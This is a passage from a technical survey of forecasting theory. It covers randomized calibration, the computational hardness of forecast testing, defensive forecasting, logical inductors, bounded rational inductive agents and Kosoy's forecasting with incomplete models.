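So far, the questions have come from a fixed distribution, but the weather need not follow any stable pattern. A weather forecaster announces a probability each day and then sees whether it rains. Like the computable predictors discussed earlier, a forecaster who uses no randomness can fail completely, because it may rain exactly on the days when the forecast is below 1/2.

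In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who picks each forecast partly at random can become calibrated on every sequence of wet and dry days, without knowing any meteorology. Passing a calibration test is therefore no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to a broad class of tests. Each test gives a verdict after a fixed number of days and, with probability at least 1 − ε, passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. For each such test, some randomized forecaster without knowledge passes with the same probability on every sequence. The argument treats the test as a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and an opponent, called nature, tries to make the forecaster fail. A forecaster who knew nature's strategy could pass with probability at least 1 − ε by reporting the true probabilities.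 By the minimax theorem, the forecaster then has a single randomized strategy that does equally well without knowing nature's. Pomatto (2021) describes later work that also finds that many tests cannot distinguish a true expert from a strategic forecaster.

The minimax argument does not account for the time needed to compute the strategy. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) constructs fast tests that no fast forecaster is likely to pass without knowing the true probabilities. Its main example treats the sequence of outcomes as a number m followed by a list of possible factors. The test fails a forecaster only if the list is the correct prime factorization of m and the forecaster gave that list a probability below ε given m. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities rarely fails, because the correct factorization rarely appears when its true probability is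 below ε.

Anyone with a forecaster that passes this test on every sequence could use it to factor numbers. To factor m, they would enter its digits as the first outcomes, then draw each later outcome at random with the probability the forecaster gives it. The result is the correct factorization with probability at least ε. For ε = 5%, about 60 attempts give a 95% chance of success, and multiplication and primality tests quickly confirm the answer.

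Weather data will not contain factorizations, but a program can easily generate sequences that do by picking two large random primes and outputting their product, followed by the primes. A forecaster that passed the test on these sequences would break many current cryptosystems. Fortnow and Vohra also construct a test that a forecaster with no knowledge of the source can pass only if it can solve every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains all problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, including all of NP.

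Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasters. This seems right for tests designed to require hard computation, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still easily achieve ordinary calibration when predicting whether it will rain.

### Calibration with many possible outcomes

Calibrated forecasts are useful even if the forecaster knows nothing. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a planner who earns $100 from a picnic on a dry day and loses $900 if it rains. The planner should hold the picnic whenever the probability of rain is below 10%. If the forecasts are calibrated, following this rule does at least about as well in the long run as always holding the picnic or always canceling it.

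For a single yes-or-no event, the classical methods have a total calibration error that grows as T^(2/3) over T days, so the average error after a million days is about 0.01, ignoring constants. Fishelson and Mohri report that the best explicit exponent is now 0.663, slightly below 2/3.

Calibration is much harder when there are d possible outcomes. In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade (2012) show that a fast calibration algorithm would also find approximate Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. In their proof, the algorithm forecasts both players' moves in each round, and each player chooses a nearly best reply to the forecast for the other. Among the rounds with roughly the same forecast, calibration makes the forecast agree with the moves played. Since each player's moves are nearly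 best replies to the forecast, they are also nearly best replies to the other player's moves.

Hazan and Kakade use weak calibration, which groups similar forecasts with smoothly varying weights instead of sharp boundaries. They prove that no algorithm can achieve it at every precision ε in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε, unless randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD, the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. Assuming that no such algorithms exist for some PPAD problem is at least as strong as assuming P ≠ NP, because if P were equal to NP, every PPAD problem could be solved in polynomial time.

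The result does not rule out algorithms that are fast at a fixed precision. Older methods divide the possible forecasts into a grid of about (1/ε)^d points and need a similar number of days. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) reduces the number of days to a polynomial in d for each fixed ε, with very little computation per day. It also proves that when ε shrinks as fast as one over a polynomial in d, every forecaster needs more than polynomially many days, however much it computes.

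Fishelson and Mohri reduce the number of days to d^O(1/ε), and their algorithm can also forecast d events at once, such as rain in d cities. Each day it stores a weighted average of all past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the most recent. It then picks one of the stored averages at random, using the same weights, as its forecast. For 100 cities and ε = 0.1, setting the unknown constants in the exponents to 1 gives 10²⁰ days, compared with 10¹⁰⁰ for the grid.

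## Logical inductors and agents that bet on computations

Foster and Vohra's forecaster becomes calibrated by choosing forecasts partly at random. A deterministic forecaster can also succeed if the tests' results change gradually with the forecast instead of switching at a sharp boundary. This approach, called defensive forecasting, treats each test as a trader who bets against the forecaster, and the forecaster looks for a probability at which the trader has nothing to gain.

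### A price that stops one trader

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. A forecaster announces a probability p and must buy or sell any number of tickets at p dollars each. Before the announcement, a trader commits to buying 0.6 − p tickets, or selling p − 0.6 tickets if p is above 0.6. If p is 0.5, the trader buys a tenth of a ticket, gaining 5 cents if it rains and losing 5 cents if it doesn't. If p is 0.6, the trader buys nothing and gains nothing.

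*Defensive forecasting* proves that the forecaster can keep the capital of any trader with a continuous rule from growing, even if an opponent chooses the weather after hearing the forecast. Let S(p) be the number of tickets the trader buys at price p, with negative values for selling, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. The trader then gains S(p) × (y − p). If S(p) is zero at some price, the forecaster announces that price and the trader gains nothing. Otherwise, because S is continuous, the trader either buys at every price or sells at every price. If the trader always buys, the forecaster sets the price at 1, so the trader pays $1 for each ticket, which is worth at most $1. If the trader always sells, the forecaster sets the price at 0, so the trader gives the tickets away.

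The quality of the forecasts depends on the trader's rule. If that rule is 0.6 − p, the forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain every day, even if it never rains. A more useful trader buys when past forecasts close to p were too low and sells when they were too high. The forecaster has to correct these errors to keep this trader from making money.

A trader with a discontinuous rule might buy one ticket below 0.5 and sell one at 0.5 or above. No single price guarantees that this trader won't profit, but the forecaster can toss a coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.501. If the weather doesn't depend on the coin, the trader's expected gain is only a tenth of a cent. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that the randomized method follows from the continuous one by smoothing out the trader's rule. For an event with two outcomes, the forecaster only needs to randomize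 between two forecasts.

### Many traders, many tickets

Suppose a second trader buys 2 × (0.3 − p) tickets. The two traders together buy 1.2 − 3p, which is zero at a price of 0.4. At that price the first trader buys 0.2 tickets and the second sells 0.2. Their combined wealth stays the same, but if it rains, the first wins 12 cents from the second. One trader could keep winning from another forever if the loser had unlimited credit. The forecaster therefore gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could lose more than its remaining budget. When the traders' combined gains and everyone's losses are bounded, no single trader can win without limit.

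When there are tickets on several events, the forecaster has to find all the prices at once. Consider a procedure that takes a list of prices, adds to each price the net number of tickets that the traders would buy, and moves any result outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this procedure leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders as a group buy a ticket only if it costs $1 and sell one only if it costs $0, so they can't make a combined profit whatever happens.

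### The logical induction criterion

Kosoy's theory leaves aside bets that may never be settled, such as whether an odd perfect number exists. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use a market to put a price on every sentence of a formal language, including sentences like this one. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The definition has three parts:

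- A deductive process is an algorithm that publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, on day n it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A market is a computable sequence of prices, which gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 on each day.
- A trader is an algorithm that writes a trading rule each day. The rule says how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of all prices up to and including that day's.

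Because many of the sentences in a trader's portfolio will still be undecided, Garrabrant and colleagues value the portfolio under every plausible assignment of "true" and "false". An assignment is plausible if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if the portfolio's values, taken over all days and all plausible assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader that runs in time polynomial in n exploits it.

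A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in each of two sentences, at 20 and 30 cents a share, for $5 in total. If the deductive process then lists the theorem that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10 under every plausible assignment, even if neither sentence is ever proved. A trader can exploit a market that keeps offering such prices.

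Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. On day n their algorithm does the following.

1. Take the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and multiply the trades of the k-th trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b).
3. Add up all the trades.
4. Search through fractions for prices at which the combined trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under any assignment.

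The combined gain over all days is less than $1, and the scaled-down copies can lose at most $2 in total. Each copy's scaled-down gain is therefore at most $3, which is 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars before scaling. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. If a trader could exploit the market, its losses would stay within some budget b, and the copy with that budget would make the same trades and the same unlimited profit, which would contradict the limit.

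### What the prices learn

Each consequence of the criterion has a similar proof. If prices lacked the property in question, a fast trader could exploit the market. One consequence is that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader who never held more than one share could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents each time.

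The limiting prices satisfy the laws of probability. The limiting price is 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences. For a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, it is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell toward 0, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, and so on. The total cost would never exceed $1, while the possible value of the shares would keep growing.

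If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, an inductor based on them therefore has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1 for the claim that no infinite size falls between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. The same would be true of the claim that no odd perfect number exists, if the axioms can't settle it. Its price would then not approach 1, even if the claim were true, however many numbers the deductive process had checked. Some philosophers have wanted confidence in a true generalization to approach certainty as examples accumulate, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this and also be logically consistent in the limit.

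Market prices also come to reflect patterns before the proofs are found. If a polynomial-time algorithm writes down one theorem φₙ for each day n, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, φₙ might say that a certain slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. If this is true for every n, then for large enough n the price of φₙ is near 1 by day n, perhaps long before anyone could finish running the program. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying cheap shares in these sentences and waiting for the proofs. Similarly, if exactly one of three sentences is true on each day, their prices that day add up to nearly 1, even when it is hard to tell which one is true.

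Calibration for logical inductors applies to any sequence of decidable sentences, one per day, that a polynomial-time algorithm can write down. It concerns, for example, the days on which that day's sentence has a price between 0.7 and 0.8, with days near the boundaries counted only in part. If there are infinitely many such days and the share of true sentences among them converges, the limit lies between 0.7 and 0.8. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

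The exception matters when the sentences come in clusters. Suppose all the sentences in a cluster say that the same remote digit of π is even, and the clusters have sizes 1, 10, 100 and so on. When a cluster ends, it makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences rises to at least about 90% after an even digit and falls to about 10% or less after an odd one. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence but looks badly calibrated at the end of every cluster. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error does tend to zero on subsequences where a fast algorithm can compute each answer before the next price is due.

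A sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every fast rule that selects infinitely many of them, the fraction of selected sentences that are true tends to p. The rule may depend continuously on the market's prices. For such a sequence, the price of φₙ on day n tends to p. If extremely remote digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents until there is time to compute the digit. Like Kosoy's estimate of 1/2 for a hard-core bit, this price is a probability for an answer that is already determined.

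Logical inductors can also price sentences about their own prices. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Traders could profit by buying it if the price were clearly below 50 cents, since it would then be true, and by selling it if the price were clearly above, since it would then be false. The only price they can't exploit is close to 50 cents. The market can find such a price because the traders' rules are continuous, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

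### Fast traders and a slow forecaster

Only the traders have to run in polynomial time. The algorithm that sets the prices simulates many traders, tries every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences they mention, and searches for suitable fractions to use as prices. A hundred sentences have up to 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as abysmal but give no figure for it. They call it "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

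A polynomial-time market can't satisfy the criterion if its axioms are strong enough to describe computations. A trader could work out the day's price of the self-referential sentence in advance, then buy one share if it was below 50 cents and sell one if it wasn't. Because the trader already knows the price, its order is a fixed number of shares, which the continuity rule allows. Each trade earns at least 50 cents. The trader can keep its losses bounded by waiting until one sentence is settled before trading in the next.

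There is also no computable rate of convergence. Suppose a computable function gave, for any provable sentence and any margin ε, a day after which the sentence's price stays above 1 − ε. One could then decide whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price that breaks this guarantee for some ε. One or the other would always turn up, because an unprovable sentence has a limiting price below 1. But no algorithm can decide provability for axioms strong enough to describe computations, so no such computable function exists.

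The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to 0, or if its prices are changed in any other way on finitely many days. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory sets no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, say that limiting traders to polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A market built for linear-time traders would take less computation to run but would learn fewer patterns.

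An optimal polynomial-time estimator estimates the answers to questions drawn from a given distribution, whereas a logical inductor needs no distribution. The inductor keeps revising its price for every sentence, including those that can be neither proved nor disproved.

The time limits differ too. An optimal estimator must run in polynomial time, so one may not exist without advice, whereas a computable logical inductor always exists. An optimal estimator is guaranteed to have nearly as low a squared error as every fast competitor, and the definition specifies how quickly any gap must shrink. A logical inductor guarantees only that traders can't make unlimited profits, and the errors it eliminates may persist for an uncomputably long time.

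### The best program for a machine

Good probabilities don't guarantee good decisions. An agent could use a logical inductor to estimate the reward of each option and choose the option with the highest estimate. But if it never takes an option, no bet on that option's reward is settled, so the market may keep undervaluing it forever.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), ask which program a designer should install on a given machine, rather than which option is best. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run achieves a higher expected utility in the given environment. A route planner that finds a good route in one second can therefore be better than one that finds the perfect route after the driver has passed the turn. Their main example is an automated mail-sorting facility.

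This standard applies to a real machine with a fixed speed, so it avoids the trouble with limits, but programs that meet it are hard to find. Sanmay Das points out that designing the optimal agent is itself intractable, and that it isn't obvious which problems the designer should expect the agent to face. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which is closer to how complexity theorists compare algorithms.

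### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines an agent that learns to make an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given. A hypothesis is an algorithm that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent considers a class of hypotheses, such as all those that run in O(g(t)) time in round t, for a fixed function g.

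The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards must have no positive limit, so that for every ε > 0 this average eventually stays below ε.
- It covers every hypothesis in the class. Either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in only finitely many rounds, or the agent has tested it and found it unreliable. A test is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum of (reward − promise) over its tests, and this record must tend to minus infinity over the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate.

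Neither condition is enough by itself. An agent can avoid overestimating by always taking a bad option and expecting little from it. Coverage rules this out because a reliable hypothesis that promises more would force the agent to raise its estimates, and the agent would then have to obtain that higher reward to avoid overestimating.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a sure payment or a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise. The sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises that amount. Its record is always 0, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, its record would grow by about 0.01 per test, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same argument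 works for any promise below 1/2. The agent must therefore average at least (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6 per round, which requires taking the bet when the sure payment is 0.3 and declining it when the sure payment is 0.7, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for pseudorandom lotteries in general. Suppose one option's payoffs have means μₜ that a hypothesis can compute, and no selection rule within the agent's time limit can pick out rounds with a different average payoff. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the μₜ. This is only a lower bound because another option may be better.

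Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids its promise, but no more than its current wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that overpromise lose money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance in every round. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so it can afford further tests, while the total paid to all hypotheses per round tends to zero.

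This agent needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses. If they run in time g(t), the agent can run in time g(t) × q(t), where q may grow as slowly as desired. Some extra time is unavoidable. If the agent ran within g(t), a hypothesis could simulate it, recommend an option the agent would not take, and predict a reward of 1 for that option. The agent could never test this hypothesis, so it could never justify rejecting it.

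### Choices that depend on the agent

A BRIA also handles offers that depend on its own choice. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. No deterministic agent can know all mathematical facts and always take the better option here, because whichever option it chooses, the other is worth more. A BRIA learns to take the 1/2 in all but a vanishing share of rounds, since the second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

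Online learning usually judges an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it received than it would have by following the best hypothesis. No deterministic agent can achieve low regret here, because the option it declines would always seem to have given a higher reward. A randomizing agent can, if the environment can't predict its random numbers. Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a requirement of rationality, partly because minimizing regret can mean accepting a lower actual reward.

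The folk theorem for BRIAs concerns two BRIAs that repeatedly play a game, each trying to maximize only the current round's reward. A player's maximin payoff is the most that a single fixed move can guarantee. If a mixture of joint outcomes gives each player more than its maximin payoff, some pair of BRIAs settles on frequencies arbitrarily close to that mixture. Conversely, every BRIA receives at least its maximin payoff in the limit, provided its class includes the simplest hypotheses.

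In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Two BRIAs can settle on cooperating almost all the time, because this gives each of them more than the 0.2 that defecting guarantees. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 1 doesn't end the cooperation if the other player also defects in the rounds when the agent tests it, because each test then yields only 0.2. Low-regret learners, by contrast, always end up defecting.

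The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Another pair of BRIAs can settle on mutual defection 99% of the time, for an average reward of 0.204 if they cooperate in the remaining rounds. The result also depends on the agents judging an action only by what happened when they took it, even if the other player matched it by coincidence. Kosoy's conditional estimates have the same weakness when used to choose actions.

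All these guarantees hold only in the limit, which the auction can take extremely long to approach. In the paper's example, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The allowances limit total overestimation to at most about 24 after a million rounds, but finding a better hypothesis can take much longer. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always promises and delivers 0.5, while the tenth would always deliver 0.6. The tenth can't outbid the first until its allowances add up to more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. For the thousandth hypothesis, the number of rounds has more than 200,000 digits.

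A different allowance schedule could shorten these waits, but the definition of a BRIA sets no deadline. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that no theory could tell people in practice at what odds to bet on an open problem such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

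## Forecasting with incomplete models

A forecaster that learns by comparing models has to run them, so it takes more computing time than any one of them. An environment that takes as much computation as the forecaster therefore can't be one of its models. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, points out that this excludes many realistic environments. Share prices are an example, because other traders may run programs as demanding as the forecaster's own. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian inference don't cover such environments, because they apply in the realizable setting, where the true source is one of the models.

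Other methods make no assumption about the source and are guaranteed only to do about as well as the best model in the class. According to Kosoy, these guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts, because long-term forecasts provide too little data to learn from. For example, a forecaster who predicts a year ahead has to wait a year for each result. A Bayesian forecaster that has learned the true source can also make reliable long-term forecasts.

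Kosoy's proposal is to learn simple features of a complex environment without modeling the rest of it.

### Models that leave something open

In some binary sequences, each odd-numbered bit, counting from 0, copies the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. The even-numbered bits can be anything, including the results of a computation far too slow for the forecaster to run. A good forecaster should still learn to predict the copies. Marcus Hutter discussed this idea in a 2009 list of open problems about universal prediction.

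A Bayesian forecaster can fail here because it weights each model by all of its predictions together. Suppose it starts with two equally likely models. In the first, each even-numbered bit is 0 with probability 99%, and each odd-numbered bit copies the bit before it. In the second, every bit is a fair coin flip. If the copying is real but half of the even-numbered bits are 1, the pairs 00 and 11 come up equally often. Together, one 00 and one 11 have probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 under the first model and 1/16 = 0.0625 under the second. After 20 pairs, the odds favor the coin-flip model by about 100 million to one, so the forecaster gives each copied bit a probability of about 1/2, even though the first model predicts those bits correctly.

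A third model, with coin flips followed by copies, would solve this case but not every case. If 99% of the even-numbered bits are 1, a model in which every bit is independently 1 with probability 0.9 fits the data better than the third model. But after a rare 0, this better-fitting model gives the correct copy a probability of only 10%.

An incomplete model can describe the copying without predicting the even-numbered bits. Formally, it is a convex set M of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Convex means that if two distributions belong to M, so does every mixture of them, such as the one obtained by tossing a coin to choose between them. For the copied bits, M contains every distribution under which all the copies are correct with probability 1. An ordinary, complete model is a set with a single member. Kosoy describes incomplete models as a hybrid of probability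 and Knightian uncertainty, or uncertainty without probabilities.

An incomplete model can also restrict the next symbol without fully predicting it. If the possible symbols are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a model might specify only that the next symbol is odd. The symbols 1 and 3 then have a total probability of 1, divided between them in any proportion.

Another of Kosoy's examples has three symbols, each with a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This describes any process observed through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random symbol 30% of the time and the true state otherwise. If the true state is symbol i with probability qᵢ, the sensor shows i with probability

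pᵢ = 0.7qᵢ + 0.3/3 = 0.7qᵢ + 0.1.

This is never below 0.1. Conversely, any three probabilities of at least 0.1 can arise this way, with qᵢ = (pᵢ − 0.1)/0.7. So the model describes what the sensor does but does not constrain the underlying process.

### The convergence theorem

After n observations, the forecaster F outputs a probability distribution F(x₁…xₙ) over possible continuations. Conditioning an incomplete model M on the same observations gives a set M(x₁…xₙ) of distributions. If there are finitely many symbols, this set contains the conditional version of every distribution in M that gave the observations positive probability, and any limits of these. For continuous observations, Kosoy allows any closed, convex set that contains the conditional distributions.

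The theorem starts from a countable collection of incomplete models, meaning one that can be written as a list, possibly an infinite one. For every such collection there is a single forecaster F such that, for every model M in the collection and every source in M, with probability 1,

dₙ(F(x₁…xₙ), M(x₁…xₙ)) → 0 as n → ∞,

where dₙ is the distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution in the set. The forecasts therefore converge to every model in the collection that the true source satisfies, and the forecaster doesn't have to know in advance which models those are. The source can be any member of M, even one that reacts to the forecasts. If the source satisfies none of the models, the theorem guarantees nothing.

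For the copied bits, the forecaster eventually gives a probability close to 1 that the next pair will match. The same is true of the pair any fixed number of steps ahead. The theorem doesn't constrain the forecasts for the even-numbered bits.

The distance is a version of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, also called the earth mover's distance. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. More precisely, it is the largest difference between the two distributions' expected values of f, over all functions f for which the maximum of |f| and the steepness of f add up to at most 1.

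"How far" and "steepness" depend on a distance between individual sequences. In Kosoy's treatment of the copied bits, the distance between two continuations is 1 if they differ in the next symbol, 1/2 if they first differ in the symbol after that, 1/4 if they first differ one symbol later, and so on.

This scale has to restart at every step. If it started from the first symbol of the sequence, any two continuations of the same 20 observations would be within 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of each other. Every forecast, however bad, would then converge to the model.

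The choice of scale determines how far ahead the forecasts have to be reliable. With this scale, if a forecast made at the start of a pair is at distance d from the copying model, it gives a mismatch in that pair a probability of at most 3d. For the pair ten places later, the bound is about 2.1 million times d, so it is useful only if the forecast is much closer to the model. The forecasts eventually become reliable for a pair any fixed number of places ahead, but there is no guarantee for all future pairs at once.

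Bayesian forecasters do have such a guarantee in the realizable setting. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that Bayesian forecasts converge to the truth in total variation, a result they called the merging of opinions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give the same event, including events about the infinite future. Kosoy's convergence is weaker. For example, a forecast that gives each future pair an independent 0.1% chance of a mismatch is within 0.0007 of the copying model in the earth mover's distance, but it gives 1,000 matching pairs in a row a probability of only 37%. It gives the event that all future pairs match a probability of 0, while the copying model gives it a probability of 1, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the largest possible.

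### Why the forecasts converge

Suppose the forecast in the sensor example gives the symbol 0 a probability of 5%. A ticket that pays $1 if the next symbol is 0 then costs 5 cents, but its expected value is at least 10 cents under every distribution in the model. A trader can buy it and profit on average without knowing which of these distributions is true.

Such a bet exists whenever the forecast lies outside the set. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about convex sets, gives a hyperplane (a plane generalized to any number of dimensions) that separates the forecast from the set. This hyperplane corresponds to a bet with a higher expected payoff under every member of the set than under the forecast. If the forecast is at distance r from the set, and ε is a tolerance smaller than r, Kosoy finds a bet of size at most r − ε with an expected profit of at least r(r − ε)/2. The bet shrinks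 to zero as r falls to ε, so the trader's orders change continuously with the forecast.

The argument would fail without convexity. Suppose a set contained only two distributions, one in which the next bit is certainly 0 and one in which it is certainly 1. A forecast of 1/2 is not in this set, but any bet that makes money if the bit is 0 loses money if it is 1.

Kosoy then extends the fixed-point market behind logical inductors to forecasts of infinite sequences. For any countable list of traders, which she calls gamblers, there is a forecaster against which no trader on the list can make unlimited profits while keeping its losses bounded.

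We still have to show that a trader would make an unlimited profit if the forecasts stayed away from M. Some bets concern the distant future and take a long time to settle, so a trader who bet at every step could have too many open at once. Kosoy's trader therefore places a new bet only when the best and worst possible totals from its earlier bets differ by at most 1.

The trader could also be unlucky. But if a bet's stake is the gap between its best and worst payoffs, the trader's expected profit on each bet is at least a fixed fraction α of the stake. For the 5-cent ticket, α is at least 1/20. Kosoy rescales the bets so that no stake exceeds 1, then groups them into batches whose stakes add up to at least 1. Over k batches the expected profit is at least αk, and the probability that bad luck costs the trader more than k^(3/4) is at most e^(−√k/18). These probabilities have a finite sum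 over all k, so with probability 1 such bad luck happens only finitely often. With α = 1/20, the expected profit exceeds k^(3/4) after 160,000 batches.

If the stakes added up to infinity, the trader would therefore make an unlimited profit with bounded losses, which the market prevents, so their total must be finite. The trader's open bets then become small enough for it to bet at every step, and its expected profits shrink to zero. This is possible only if the distance between the forecast and M eventually stays below every number greater than ε. Kosoy includes a trader for every model at each of the tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These traders form a countable list, so one forecaster can handle them all, and its forecasts converge to every true model.

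### Sleeping experts and credal sets

An older method also handles the copied bits. In 1997 Yoav Freund, Robert Schapire, Yoram Singer and Manfred Warmuth studied experts that may "sleep", or make no prediction, in some rounds. The copying rule can be an expert that predicts only the odd-numbered bits.

The forecaster announces a weighted average of the predictions of the experts that are awake. After each bit, it multiplies the weight of each of these experts by

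(probability the expert gave to the bit) / (probability the average gave to it).

This leaves the awake experts' total weight unchanged, and sleeping experts keep their weights, so no weight can rise above 1. If 1,000 experts start with equal weight, the copying expert's weight can grow by a factor of at most 1,000, so the forecaster's total logarithmic loss on the copied bits is at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. This bound holds whatever the even-numbered bits are, and the method is fast if the experts are fast and there are not too many of them.

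Kosoy notes that sleeping experts are enough for predicting the next observation if the incomplete models give exact probabilities at certain steps and none at the others. Her theorem also covers models that are "awake" at every step but predict only part of the observation, such as whether it is odd, and its forecasts extend beyond the next observation. But for the next copied bit, sleeping experts give a much stronger guarantee, with a definite limit on the total loss.

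Philosophers and statisticians used convex sets of distributions long before this work. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces them to Isaac Levi, who used the term "credal set" for a closed convex set of distributions that represents a belief, and to Peter Walley, who built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. In that tradition, someone who knows only that a symbol has a probability of at least 0.1 can report just that bound. Kosoy uses the sets as hypotheses, but her forecaster always announces a single distribution.

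This makes the forecasts harder to interpret. The forecaster might give the next even-numbered bit a 70% chance of being 1, and give the copy that follows it a 99.9% chance of matching. The 99.9% reflects a learned regularity, but the 70% may have no basis, and a reader can't tell this from the forecasts alone.

### Rates and algorithms

Limits on computation motivate the theorem, but Kosoy leaves computational complexity out of her analysis. The proof gets its forecasts from a fixed-point theorem, and uses selection theorems to choose the forecasts and bets so that they depend on past observations in a well-behaved way. These theorems show that suitable choices exist but don't give a procedure for finding them, so the forecaster may not be computable. The result also doesn't bound how long the forecaster takes to converge. The theorem therefore solves only part of the original problem. A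 simple model can now be true of an environment more complex than the forecaster, but the theorem doesn't provide a forecaster that anyone could run.

Later papers prove bounds for finite times, mostly for agents that choose actions and receive rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) bounds the regret of an agent that must learn an unknown credal set for each action. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends such bounds to a much broader class of problems, again without addressing computational efficiency.

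*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) obtains exact results for pure prediction by replacing sets of distributions with sets of possible outcomes. For example, physics and a car's design determine which positions the car can reach in the next second, but not which one the driver will choose. A hypothesis therefore assigns each situation a set of possible outcomes, and the learner also has to predict a set. The prediction is correct if it contains the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. The learner sees when it has left out the actual outcome, but gets no feedback when it has included an impossible one.

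Kosoy proves that the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or equals N, depending on the class of hypotheses. This result assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and that there are finitely many possible outcomes.

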